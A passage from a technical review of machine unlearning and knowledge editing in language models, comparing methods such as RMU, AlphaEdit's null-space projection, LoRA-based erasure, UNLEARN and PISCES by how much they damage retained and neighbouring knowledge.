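- On a random 10 percent of the other text, they switched the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model had to learn to do without them.
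- On all remaining text, the whole model trained normally.

The first model trained normally throughout. The others used masking for the last 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent of training.

To check that this worked, Wybitul and his co-authors averaged each text's final-layer activations into one vector. They compared the set of biology vectors with the set from other subjects, using three measures of entanglement. The Variance Entanglement Score compares the spread within each set with the distance between them. Maximum mean discrepancy maps both sets into another space and compares their averages there. The sliced Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one set would have to move to match the other, averaged over random directions. More masking separated biology further from the other subjects on all three measures, with the largest jump between 40 and 60 percent.

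They then erased biology from all six models with weighted gradient ascent, weight divergence regularization, and RMU. Weighted gradient ascent raises the loss on biology text, most strongly for tokens the model predicts confidently, and lowers it on retained text. Weight divergence regularization trains on retained text while pushing the weights away from their original values. For each method, they tried four to six settings with five random seeds and compared the models at the same 0.4 rise in biology loss.

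| Method | Damage to retained knowledge, most entangled model against most separated | Damage to adjacent subjects, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping standard errors | Slightly more, with overlapping standard errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

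None of the methods trained on the adjacent subjects (medicine, chemistry and earth science), so the retain loss did not protect them directly, and erasure damaged them more than it damaged distant subjects. The gradient-ascent result is the strongest evidence that separating biology also protects these adjacent subjects.

Weight divergence regularization may have benefited least from separating biology because its loss contains no biology text, and it moves the weights away from their old values without targeting biology. RMU did very little damage to any of the models, so its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20 percent masking did about as well as the most separated ones.

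The data and erasure methods were the same for all six models, so differences in data or method can't explain the results. The experiment supports the claim that shared structure causes damage, at least in small models. Wybitul and his co-authors acknowledge that masking may have changed other properties as well. For example, masking also concentrates biology knowledge in the reserved parameters, which might make it easier to remove even if its representations overlapped with others as much as before.

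The experiments varied the model but not the rank of the weight change. The results explain why erasure harms other knowledge more in some models than in others, but they do not show that adapters would do less damage than full training.

### What repeated edits do to a model

Small disturbances add up over repeated edits, but the weight change also grows. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) tests GPT-2 XL over as many as 2,000 edits. The norm of the edited matrices grew under all four editing methods, while the model's scores on eight tasks, including MMLU, declined. After 2,000 edits with ROME, activations late in the network were about half as large as in the original model.

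*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) finds the same growth in Llama3-8B. Over 10,000 edits, MEMIT increased the norm of the edited matrices to more than ten times its original value, while AlphaEdit, which confines edits to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses, only doubled it. The norm rose with every edit. MEMIT did little harm when it inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in one batch, so the number of facts alone doesn't reliably predict the damage.

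The directions of the edits also seem to matter. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that repeated edits gradually distort the dominant singular directions of a weight matrix. Removing the parts of each edit that interfered with these directions preserved more of the models' general abilities.

Edits in one language can also harm knowledge in another. Sun, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints*, made as many as 2,400 edits in six languages. They kept each new edit out of the directions that earlier edits had used, which improved results on multilingual tasks by up to 5.65 percentage points over existing methods. This fits the overlap explanation. But removing part of an update usually makes it smaller, so the improvement could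 come partly from the smaller size of the updates rather than their direction.

*On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) reviews work that attributes the damage to excessive changes to the weights, or to a high condition number (the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest). These explanations overlap with the earlier ones, since a series of edits can cause all of these problems at once.

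### Does an adapter avoid the shared directions?

Even an unrestricted update may use fewer directions than the weight matrix allows. Each token contributes a rank-one change, so the rank of a single gradient step can't exceed the number of tokens in the batch. Sondej and Yang add that most tokens have gradients close to zero, so a matrix of much lower rank can approximate the step well. Over many steps, full training can still accumulate more directions than a rank-4 adapter allows. Whether this makes full training more harmful depends on which directions each method uses.

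Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in Llama-3.1-8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They ran the original model on the forget set and identified the principal components of its MLP activations, the directions in which the activations vary most. The first few components contained most of the variation. They describe these components as widely shared across texts and the minor components as holding more specific information.

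They then erased cybersecurity knowledge with four different losses, using full fine-tuning and adapters of rank 8, 16, 32 and 64. In every case, most of the change in activations fell on the dominant components, so the adapters did not avoid the shared directions. One would expect this if training puts an adapter's few directions where the gradient is strongest, and the gradient is strongest where activations vary most.

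The measurements show how each method distributed its change but not how large the change was, so an adapter could have done less damage by making a smaller change along the same directions. The tests also did not include rank 4, which Gandikota and colleagues used.

LoRA's first training step, when B is still zero and A is random, shows how that could happen. If G is the change that a plain gradient step would make to the full matrix, the adapter's first step makes the change

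G AᵀA

apart from a scaling factor. Averaged over the random starting values, AᵀA is a multiple of the identity matrix. The adapter therefore scales progress on the forget set and first-order damage to retained knowledge by the same average factor. It makes a different-sized change without improving the trade-off between forgetting and damage. Later steps train A too, so an adapter could become more selective, but nothing in its low rank ensures that it does.

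Results that seem to favor low rank often have the same ambiguity. *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) compares low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning on LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images. With one method, which trains the model to answer "I don't know", full fine-tuning left scores of 0.106 on the forget set and 0.105 on the retain set, while adapters left 0.574 and 0.620. The paper attributes the collapse under full fine-tuning to the lack of a low-rank limit. But the adapters also left far more of the target knowledge, which could by itself explain their higher retain score.

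Two weight changes of equal size can do very different amounts of damage, just as the average disturbance to a real matrix's outputs depends on both the norm of the change and its directions. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) considers all weight changes up to a fixed size and derives the one that achieves a given amount of forgetting with the least damage to retained knowledge. That damage depends on how strongly the forget and retain gradients conflict. When they are compatible, the best change can even improve performance on retained knowledge.

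Rank sweeps have not settled whether changing fewer directions limits the damage. In the sweep that Liu and colleagues ran in *LUNE*, general ability improved with rank, which counts against that idea. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* (2026) recommends a rank of 16 or 32 for its own method and warns that much higher ranks may interfere with retained knowledge if the term protecting the retain set is too weak. Any harm from high rank may therefore depend on how well the rest of the training objective protects that knowledge.

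No published study appears to have varied the rank of an erasure while holding both the size of the weight change and the amount of forgetting equal. *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), which combines LoRA with negative preference optimization, leaves the effect of rank on quality loss to future work. The experiment would be awkward because adjusting the strength of the erasure alters both the size of the weight change and the amount of forgetting. Researchers would need to tune each rank separately, cap the norm of the LoRA update BA, and compare only runs that match on both measures. If the higher-rank runs still did more damage, especially to neighbouring concepts, that would be good evidence that the number of directions matters.

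## Choosing the directions of an update so that other knowledge is protected

The rank of an update limits how many directions it acts on, but not which ones. If a matrix had 2,000 input directions that no other knowledge used, an update of rank 2,000 confined to them would leave all other knowledge intact. A method can therefore protect other knowledge by choosing the directions of an update, whatever the update's rank.

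ROME's covariance weighting already protects other knowledge to some extent. Null-space projection is stricter. It allows an update only along input directions orthogonal to every key in a sample, and these directions form the null space.

### How AlphaEdit computes its update

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, apply this idea to the second MLP matrix, the one that ROME and MEMIT also edit. Their method has five steps:

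1. They take 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, record the model's key for each, and make these keys the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. They compute the covariance K₀K₀ᵀ, which is much smaller than K₀. In LLaMA3-8B it has 14,336 rows and columns. For any direction u, the product uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu is the sum of the squared overlaps between u and the protected keys. It is zero only if u is at right angles to all of them, so nothing is lost by working with the smaller matrix.
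3. They find the eigenvectors of the covariance. The eigenvalue of each one is its sum of squared overlaps, so a small eigenvalue marks a direction that the protected keys barely use. Exact zeros are rare in practice, and they keep every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is no more than 0.01.
4. They build the projector P = ÛÛᵀ, where the columns of Û are the eigenvectors they kept. Multiplying a vector by P leaves only its part along those directions. For a protected key this part is close to zero, so an update of the form ΔP barely changes the matrix's output for it.
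5. Among updates of this form, they find the one that minimizes the sum of three terms: the squared error on the new facts, the disturbance to facts edited earlier, and the squared size of the update.

The solution is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀP (KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

As in MEMIT, K₁ holds the new keys and R holds the intended changes. Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, and the identity matrix I comes from the penalty on the update's size. MEMIT's formula also has K₀K₀ᵀ inside the brackets, but AlphaEdit removes that term and relies on P instead.

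The rank of each update is again at most the number of facts in the batch, which was 100 in the main tests, and at most the number of directions that P keeps. Over 20 batches the ranks can add up to 2,000, but the edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has a maximum rank of 1,600. The protection therefore doesn't depend on the total change having a low rank.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with 2,000 edits on each of two data sets. The first two columns below come from CounterFact, the set of false facts used to test ROME, and the last from ZsRE, a set of questions and answers:

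| LLaMA3-8B | New answer preferred (%) | Neighbour score (%) | Accuracy on unrelated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 89.5 | 31.9 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 51.6 | 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 67.9 | 32.6 |

Adding the projection to MEMIT and two other editing methods improved editing performance by an average of 28 percent and general ability by 43 percent. This is better evidence that directions matter than most comparisons of adapters with full training, because the projection was the only change.

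However, close neighbours were still hard to protect. The neighbour score fell by almost 22 points, while accuracy on unrelated questions did not fall at all. For an edit that moves the Mexican municipality of Acolman to Poland, the neighbour prompts are about the locations of Guadalajara and Cancun. The unrelated questions cover subjects such as the Sahara.

### A worked example in three dimensions

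Suppose the protected keys are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the target key is (0.9, 0, 0.436). All three have length one. The covariance of the protected keys is

K₀K₀ᵀ = [0.64 0.48 0; 0.48 1.36 0; 0 0 0]

Its eigenvalues are 1.6, 0.4 and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is the third axis, (0, 0, 1), so P keeps a vector's third coordinate and sets the other two to zero.

A plain rank-one edit changes the output for the first protected key by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the intended change. The projected edit can use only the third axis, where the target has a coordinate of 0.436. To give the target the full change, the edit's input direction must be (0, 0, 1/0.436), or about (0, 0, 2.29). This edit leaves the outputs for both protected keys unchanged, but it is 2.3 times as large as the plain edit.

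The last row of this table adds a key that was not in the protected sample:

| | Plain edit | Projected edit |
|---|---|---|
| Input direction | (0.9, 0, 0.436) | (0, 0, 2.29) |
| Size of input direction | 1 | 2.29 |
| Movement of target | 1 | 1 |
| Movement of protected key (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.72 | 0 |
| Movement of protected key (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Movement of unsampled key (0, 0.9, 0.436) | 0.19 | 1 |

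The unsampled key has little in common with the target, and the plain edit hardly affects its output. The projected edit changes its output by the full amount intended for the target, because the two keys differ only in their first two coordinates, which the projection removes.

Both edits have rank one, so the whole difference between them comes from direction and size.

If the part of the target outside the span of the protected keys (the set of all their linear combinations) has length s, an exact projected edit must be 1/s times as large as a plain one. This factor grows without limit as the target approaches the span.

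AlphaEdit avoids very large updates through its size penalty, but then the edit may fail. For one fact and a target key of length one, its formula produces only s²/(1 + s²) of the intended change:

| Part of target outside the span (s) | Angle to the span | Size of an exact edit | Change produced by AlphaEdit's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.436 | 26° | 2.3 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 12° | 5 | 4% |
| 0.1 | 6° | 10 | 1% |
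| 0.05 | 3° | 20 | 0.2% |

The trend also holds in real models, but the percentages don't, because real keys have different lengths. The success rate of 98.9 percent shows that real edits usually have enough room, but the trend matters for erasing a concept. If the protected sample includes general virology, keys for bioweapons may lie close to its span, and the erasure must then be either large or weak. Leaving virology out of the sample makes the erasure easier but removes the protection where it is most needed.

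### Protecting earlier edits as well

AlphaEdit protects facts from earlier batches only through a penalty. Sun and colleagues, whose multilingual method kept new edits out of directions that earlier edits had used, turn this penalty into a constraint. After each batch of 100 edits, they add its keys to a running average of the covariance and recompute the projector.

Editing accuracy improved by at most 2.20 percentage points over existing methods, less than half the largest gain on multilingual tasks. The gain may be smaller because each batch can use up to 100 new directions, which leaves less room for later edits.

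### Projection inside a LoRA adapter

Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, limit both the number of directions and the choice of them. Their weight change is

ΔW = (α/r) B A P⊥

where P⊥ removes the protected directions from an input before it reaches A. Training changes only A and B, so the update stays within the allowed directions throughout.

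Ju and colleagues restrict the directions of an update much less than AlphaEdit does. AlphaEdit allows only directions along which the protected keys have almost no component. Ju and colleagues find the 128 strongest directions in each matrix's input activations on retained text, then block only as many of these, strongest first, as they need to cover 90 percent of the squared activation within the 128. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, at least 3,968 directions remain open, and activations on retained text may still have small components along many of them. This protects retained text less but leaves more room to erase something close to it.

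They placed rank-64 adapters on the attention matrices of the last 16 layers. The training objective lowers the probability of the original answer, raises the probability of a prepared refusal, and includes an ordinary retain loss. In one experiment they made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct forget 5 percent of TOFU's invented authors, then left out one component at a time:

| | Match with retained answers | Overall utility | Extractable share of erased answers |
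|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Complete method | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| No projection | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| No retain loss | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the same rank and objective, the projection raised utility from 0.61 to 0.69. Varying the rank from 8 to 128 with the projection in place did not change utility or the match with retained answers much, so in this setting the choice of directions mattered more than their number.

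As with the multilingual method, some of the projection's benefit could come from a smaller weight change. Even with the projection, utility fell to zero without a retain loss, much as MMLU accuracy collapsed with Gandikota and colleagues' unprojected adapters.

The erased model also behaved differently from a model that had never learned about these authors. A statistical test easily distinguished the two models' answers (p ≈ 0.000001). This may be because the erased model was trained to refuse.

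On hazardous knowledge, they report accuracy on MMLU subjects adjacent to the erased one, such as genetics for biosecurity:

| Zephyr-7B | WMDP (%) | All MMLU (%) | Adjacent MMLU subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity erased | 63.6 → 27.3 | 57.7 → 56.5 | 64.9 → 63.9 |
| Cybersecurity erased | 44.7 → 27.7 | 57.7 → 57.5 | 55.3 → 52.3 |

Erasing cybersecurity lowered scores on adjacent subjects by 3.0 points and on MMLU as a whole by 0.2. Erasing biosecurity lowered both by about one point. These losses are small, but the projection's contribution is unclear because the tests that left out one component covered only the invented authors. Gandikota and colleagues' rank-4 adapters erased both subjects at once and reached similar scores on Zephyr without a projection.

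The rival methods in this comparison did much worse, possibly because of their settings. Ju and colleagues report that RMU reduced Zephyr's MMLU score to 23.0 percent, but the score barely fell when Gandikota and colleagues ran RMU.

### Projecting the outputs instead of the inputs

*ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses projection for two purposes. Its method for erasing a few facts replaces the matrix W with DW and restricts D so that DW cannot produce any output along the original outputs of those facts. It also trains DW to return a neutral output for them, such as the output for an end-of-text marker.

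Here the projection erases the target facts and does not protect other knowledge. It applies to every input, so another fact loses part of its output if that output has a component along an erased direction. For example, erasing the location of one French town could remove a direction that the model also uses for other French towns. A separate penalty discourages changes to the outputs for 100,000 sampled keys, but it can't restore a direction that the projection has removed.

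The change, DW − W, is nevertheless low-rank. Expanding the formula for D shows that its rank is at most twice the number of erased facts, so at most 100 for the 50 facts in the main tests.

The version for many facts uses the null space of the protected keys, as AlphaEdit does, and finds the update by gradient descent. Lin and colleagues used it to erase 1,000 CounterFact facts from Llama-3.2-3B, and ran the editing methods with a neutral target for comparison:

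| Llama-3.2-3B | Probability of erased answers (%) | Same, on paraphrases (%) | Accuracy on neighbours (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | 12.9 |
| MEMIT | 13.8 | 14.5 | 17.8 | 12.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 1.4 | 10.2 | 15.7 | 12.8 |
| ZeroUnlearn | 0.0 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.7 |

Each step towards more complete forgetting also reduced accuracy on nearby facts. ZeroUnlearn lost about 40 percent of the original accuracy on these facts and AlphaEdit lost 24 percent, although perplexity on ordinary text hardly changed with either method. The projection seems to protect general language ability much better than it protects nearby facts.

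Erasure was also less complete on ZsRE, where the probability of the original answers fell only from 33.8 to 25.3 percent.

### Protection covers only the sampled keys

AlphaEdit's proof concerns the keys in K₀. To test how much the size of this sample matters, Fang and colleagues reduced it in steps to a tenth of the original. With the smallest sample, edits on LLaMA3 still succeeded 95.2 percent of the time, but the neighbour score dropped from 67.9 to 56.1.

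The number of keys partly explains this. If each sampled fact supplies one key, a tenth of the sample is 10,000 keys, which can span at most 10,000 of the matrix's 14,336 input dimensions. At least 4,336 directions then have an eigenvalue of zero, even if the model uses them heavily outside the sample. The full sample avoids this problem, but it may still contain few keys close to a given target.

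Even the sampled keys are only approximately protected, because a direction counts as "null" if its eigenvalue is below a cut-off. If a protected key overlaps by 0.01 with the direction of an edit, its squared overlap is 0.0001, far below the cut-off of 0.01. But if the target is so close to the protected span that an exact edit must have size 20, the protected key's output still moves by 0.2 of the intended change. The cut-off is also arbitrary, since doubling all the activations would quadruple every eigenvalue without changing the facts the model stores.

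Context is harder to cover than either of these. A key depends on the text before it, so sampling a fact in one passage doesn't protect it in every other passage. If a prompt mentions Acolman and later Guadalajara, the edit changes the vector at "Acolman", and attention in later layers can carry that change to "Guadalajara". The edited matrix returns the correct output for the sampled key, but the key at "Guadalajara" may now be different. Editing several layers makes this worse, because a change in the first can alter the keys that reach the next.

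### Tests with more edits and newer models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the main scores for 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. The table gives the share of edited facts for which the model preferred the new answer:

| | 2,000 edits (%) | 5,000 edits (%) | 10,000 edits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
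| GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |

At 5,000 edits, all four models chose between the old and new answers at about chance level. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the edits may have filled the available null space. That would fit GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-3B, but GPT-J recovered almost completely after another 5,000 edits, when the space should have been even fuller. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether this recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. General ability also declined in LLaMA3-8B, whose MMLU F1 score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

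AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma-2. The Phi-3 result is hard to interpret because the unedited model already preferred the false answers 46 percent of the time, against 8 to 22 percent for the models in the table. On Gemma-2, only 45 percent of edits succeeded, and the neighbour score fell from 86 to 55 percent. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this to a normalization step after Gemma-2's MLP, which rescales the edited output. This could explain why the edits failed, but it explains the drop in the neighbour score less easily. If the matrix's output for a protected key is unchanged, the normalized output is unchanged too. The damage must therefore have reached the neighbours through keys outside the protected sample, or through their context.

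They also found that edited models wrote incoherent text even when their scores on the edited facts matched those in the original study. A bug in the text-generation code explained the same problem in unedited models, but fixing it did not help the edited ones. They could not determine whether the remaining fault lies in the published code or in the edits.

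## Whether a concept occupies few directions in the weights

AlphaEdit and similar methods work out which directions to avoid from the knowledge they protect. Other methods look for the directions of the knowledge to be removed, on the assumption that there are few of them. Three claims are easily confused here:

- A low-rank weight change is enough to suppress a concept.
- The model's activations on texts about the concept span few dimensions.
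- The weights encode the concept in few directions.

The adapter experiments support the claim about suppression. They don't show that the weights encode the concept compactly.

### A rank-one change that silences 100 facts

Suppose an MLP stores 100 facts about viruses. Its input has one coordinate that equals 1 whenever the text is about viruses, plus one coordinate for each fact. The input for fact i is then xᵢ = c + eᵢ, where c is the unit vector for viruses and eᵢ is the unit vector for that fact.

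The first matrix has one row per fact, kᵢ = c + eᵢ, and each neuron outputs only the part of its match that exceeds 1.5. The second matrix holds the values v₁ to v₁₀₀, which point in 100 independent directions. Subtracting c from every row of the first matrix is a rank-one change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Match between an input and its own row | 2 | 1 |
| Match between an input and any other row | 1 | 0 |
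| Output for fact i | 0.5 vᵢ | 0 |
| Independent directions among the stored values | 100 | 100 |

The network no longer returns any of the 100 facts because the edit blocked a route they shared. Every value is still in the second matrix, and adding c back to the rows restores all the facts.

The number of dimensions that activations span can be just as misleading. For example, 100 inputs of length one can be spaced evenly around a circle, each with its own neuron whose weight row equals that input and whose threshold is 0.999. Adjacent inputs are 3.6° apart, so each has a dot product of only 0.998 with its neighbour's row and activates only its own neuron. The inputs span two dimensions, but the neurons they activate can still write 100 values in 100 independent directions.

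### Counting directions in activations

Even in activations, deleting one direction is rarely enough to remove a concept. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests networks on small formal tasks, such as parity, which is deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. On parity and one other task, deleting a single activation direction reduced the models' above-chance performance by at most 4.9 percent.

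The study then deletes more directions until a newly trained linear classifier can no longer predict the answer from the activations. In one case, this took 23 directions for parity, but deleting them did not hurt the model's performance, so the classifier had been using information that the model's performance did not depend on at that layer. In another test, deleting 256 directions removed 71 percent of the language model Pythia's above-chance performance, while deleting 256 random directions removed 2.4 percent.

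The comparison with random directions is important because deleting many directions can do damage wherever they point. On a bracket-matching task, deleting 256 random directions reduced Pythia's performance by 42 percent, since they made up a third of the layer.

A matrix can also appear to have a higher rank than its function requires. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) combines weights from attention heads in Llama-2-7B into a transformation that brings out the concept a word stands for. The transformation appears to have full rank, but low-rank versions performed just as well.

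### Subtracting a matrix trained for the task

Lizzo and Heck (2024), in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*, look for a task's directions in the weights. They applied their method to Llama 2 70B in three steps:

1. They replace the model's weights with random ones and train on the task one layer at a time, starting with the first. They train only the attention matrices, each as a product of two thin matrices with a rank of at most 16. This gives a task matrix T for each attention matrix.
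2. They train matrices for a related task in the same way. From each singular vector of T, they subtract its components along the singular vectors of the related task's matrix.
3. They rebuild T from what remains and subtract it from the pretrained weights.

The table gives each task's score in the original model, after subtracting all of T, and after subtracting T without the overlap.

| Task removed | Score on removed task | Related task | Score on related task |
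|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 0.483 → 0.017 → 0.087 | Arithmetic | 0.991 → 0.633 → 0.956 |
| Arithmetic | 0.991 → 0.028 → 0.825 | GSM8K | 0.483 → 0.087 → 0.461 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about books and film scripts) | 0.778 → 0.118 → 0.135 | NaturalQuestions | 0.680 → 0.263 → 0.628 |
| NaturalQuestions (search queries) | 0.680 → 0.142 → 0.147 | NarrativeQA | 0.778 → 0.419 → 0.703 |

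MMLU fell by less than two points in every case. Gradient ascent lowered the NarrativeQA score slightly further, to 0.094, but also lowered the NaturalQuestions score to 0.415.

Lizzo and Heck also varied the rank of T from 1 to 32. Removing NarrativeQA lowered the model's score on it to 0.167 at rank 1, compared with 0.128 at rank 4 and 0.134 at rank 32. One direction per matrix therefore achieved about 94 percent of the forgetting seen at rank 4. But the model has 80 layers, so this adds up to at least 80 directions.

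These results are good evidence that low-rank changes can suppress a task, but much weaker evidence about how the model stores it. A rank-one change to each attention matrix can hardly contain everything a model needs to answer questions about novels. It is also unclear why T should match anything in the pretrained weights, since two networks trained from different random weights have little reason to use the same internal directions for the same task.

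The later paper *QR-Erase* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes making the task matrices by LoRA fine-tuning, which would at least tie them to the pretrained model. But the fine-tuning update reflects what the model had to change to do better on the task, which may differ from what it already knew. Subtracting that update pushes the model the opposite way, much as gradient ascent does. Subtracting random matrices of the same rank and norm would be a useful control, but the 2024 paper reports no such test. The stable MMLU scores do suggest that T affects the target task specifically.

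### How much related tasks share

Leaving out the overlap prevented 79 to 94 percent of the damage to the related task in all four cases. It hardly reduced forgetting for the two question-answering tasks. The directions that damaged the related task were mostly not the ones needed to suppress the target.

For arithmetic, by contrast, leaving out the overlap with GSM8K undid 83 percent of the forgetting. Lizzo and Heck suggest that the directions for arithmetic lie inside the larger set for word problems. Geometry alone can't explain this, because the overlap between two 16-dimensional subspaces is the same measured from either one, and neither can lie strictly inside the other. Their explanation could still be right if the arithmetic matrix acts mainly along a few of its 16 directions.

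Another, simpler explanation is that a model needs arithmetic to solve word problems, so an edit that leaves GSM8K performance almost intact has to leave most arithmetic intact too. We can't determine from the scores how much of this comes from shared directions. For that, we would need the angles between the two subspaces, weighted by how strongly each matrix acts along its directions.

The directions also depend on the language of the texts used to find them. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) used translations of TOFU's facts about invented authors and reported substantial overlap between the task matrices for different languages. Removing the shared part caused forgetting across languages, while removing the part specific to one language mainly affected that language.

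An erasure based on one language can miss some of the directions a concept occupies. After UNLEARN used English to erase facts from Llama 3, the model passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and romanized Hindi, but failed it in Hindi script. When the erasure used Hindi script, the model passed only in Hindi script. Lizzo and Heck caution that models may represent knowledge from pretraining differently from TOFU's invented facts.

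### Does the best low-rank approximation matter?

UNLEARN finds its directions with a singular value decomposition, which gives the best approximation of a matrix at any chosen rank. In *QR-Erase*, Lizzo and Heck replace this decomposition with pivoted QR, which requires less computation. Pivoted QR picks the column of T with the largest remaining length, turns it into a new direction, removes that direction from the other columns, and repeats. The resulting subspace is close to the best one when the singular values drop sharply after the chosen rank.

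They then subtract the following matrix from the weights:

T̃ = (I − Pᵣ)T

where Pᵣ projects onto the directions found for the knowledge to be kept. If W acts on an input x as Wx, this restricts the outputs of the change, whereas AlphaEdit restricts the inputs. A text that should be unaffected can still trigger the change, but the resulting shift has no component along the protected output directions.

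Lizzo and Heck used rank 4 for text. In a speech experiment, they chose rank 8 for the singular value decomposition and rank 10 for pivoted QR, which took about a third as long. Higher ranks approximated T more accurately but changed forgetting and retention by less than 1 percent. This is again evidence about what is enough to suppress a task, and it suggests that erasure does not require an accurate approximation of T.

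They also edited only the layers where T had an above-average norm. These are the results for removing arithmetic from Llama-3-70B:

| | Arithmetic | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.995 | 0.505 |
| UNLEARN, all layers | 0.828 | 0.482 |
| UNLEARN, selected layers | 0.201 | 0.484 |
| QR-Erase, all layers | 0.813 | 0.475 |
| QR-Erase, selected layers | 0.203 | 0.481 |

The scores for UNLEARN in all layers may not come from new runs. The paper reports three scores, including MMLU, for this method and for each of three older ones. Eleven of these twelve scores equal the 2024 results on Llama 2 multiplied by the ratio between the two original models' scores, even though the word-problem test changed from GSM8K to MATH. The comparison between the two decompositions on this task is therefore uncertain.

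Forgetting became much stronger when only selected layers were edited. Lizzo and Heck conclude that the knowledge is concentrated in those layers, but if it were, skipping the other layers should have made little difference. Unless other settings changed too, the edits to the other layers must have partly cancelled the effect of editing the selected ones. The norm of T doesn't capture such interactions, since it only measures how much training changed each layer.

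It is also strange that a model scoring 0.203 on arithmetic does almost as well as before on MATH, which often requires calculation. The edit may have disrupted how the model responds to the arithmetic benchmark's prompts more than its ability to calculate.

A speech result raises a similar doubt. Lizzo and Heck edited Qwen3-Omni to erase a random tenth of the recordings used to train it to identify speakers. Restricting the edit to selected layers lowered accuracy on these recordings from 52.5 to 15.7 percent, while accuracy on test recordings was 85.9 percent. A model that had never trained on the erased recordings should do about as well on them as on the test recordings if it had heard the same speakers elsewhere, so the edit apparently did more than remove what the model had learned from those recordings.

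### PISCES edits features in the MLP weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) looks for a concept directly in the pretrained weights. Its method, PISCES, edits the MLP value vectors, which are the vectors that each neuron adds to the MLP's output. One value vector can mix several concepts, so PISCES first decomposes it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set, each with its own direction.

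The method has four steps:

1. They use autoencoders that others had trained on MLP outputs and apply them to individual value vectors. They argue that this works because every output is a sum of value vectors. However, an autoencoder trained on sums may not split the individual parts correctly.
2. They find features for the concept by checking which words each feature makes more or less likely. For Greek culture, they kept a feature tied to "Greek" and "Greece" and rejected one that covered many nationalities. They also dropped features whose removal clearly lowered MMLU scores on a validation set.
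3. They select the value vectors in which these features are strong. Editing every vector would add up too many small errors from the autoencoder.
4. They set the features to a negative value in the selected vectors, then rebuild the vectors and put them back into the model.

PISCES is close to a low-rank method. If its autoencoder rebuilt the vectors perfectly, the change in each layer could write only along the directions of the selected features, so the rank of the change could not exceed the number of those features. The autoencoder's errors can add other directions. The main difference from adapter training is that the researchers choose the output directions by inspecting the weights.

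Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried setting each feature to between minus 4 and minus 50 times its strongest value in any of the layer's value vectors. These negative values push the output away from the concept. If the concept were stored only in these features, setting them to zero should be enough to erase it, but they did not try zero.

### PISCES compared with adapters

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared PISCES with ELM (Gandikota and colleagues' adapter method) and three other methods on eleven concepts. They tried 100 settings per method for each concept and model. All scores are percentages of the original model's score. The relearning column shows accuracy on the erased concept after fine-tuning on related text that did not contain the answers.

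| Model and method | Erased concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

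On Gemma, PISCES and ELM erased almost the same amount, but ELM also removed nearly three times as much of the model's knowledge of similar subjects. This is strong evidence that low rank alone does not protect such knowledge. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to ELM, which was trained here on one Wikipedia article per concept, whereas Gandikota and colleagues had used thousands of passages.

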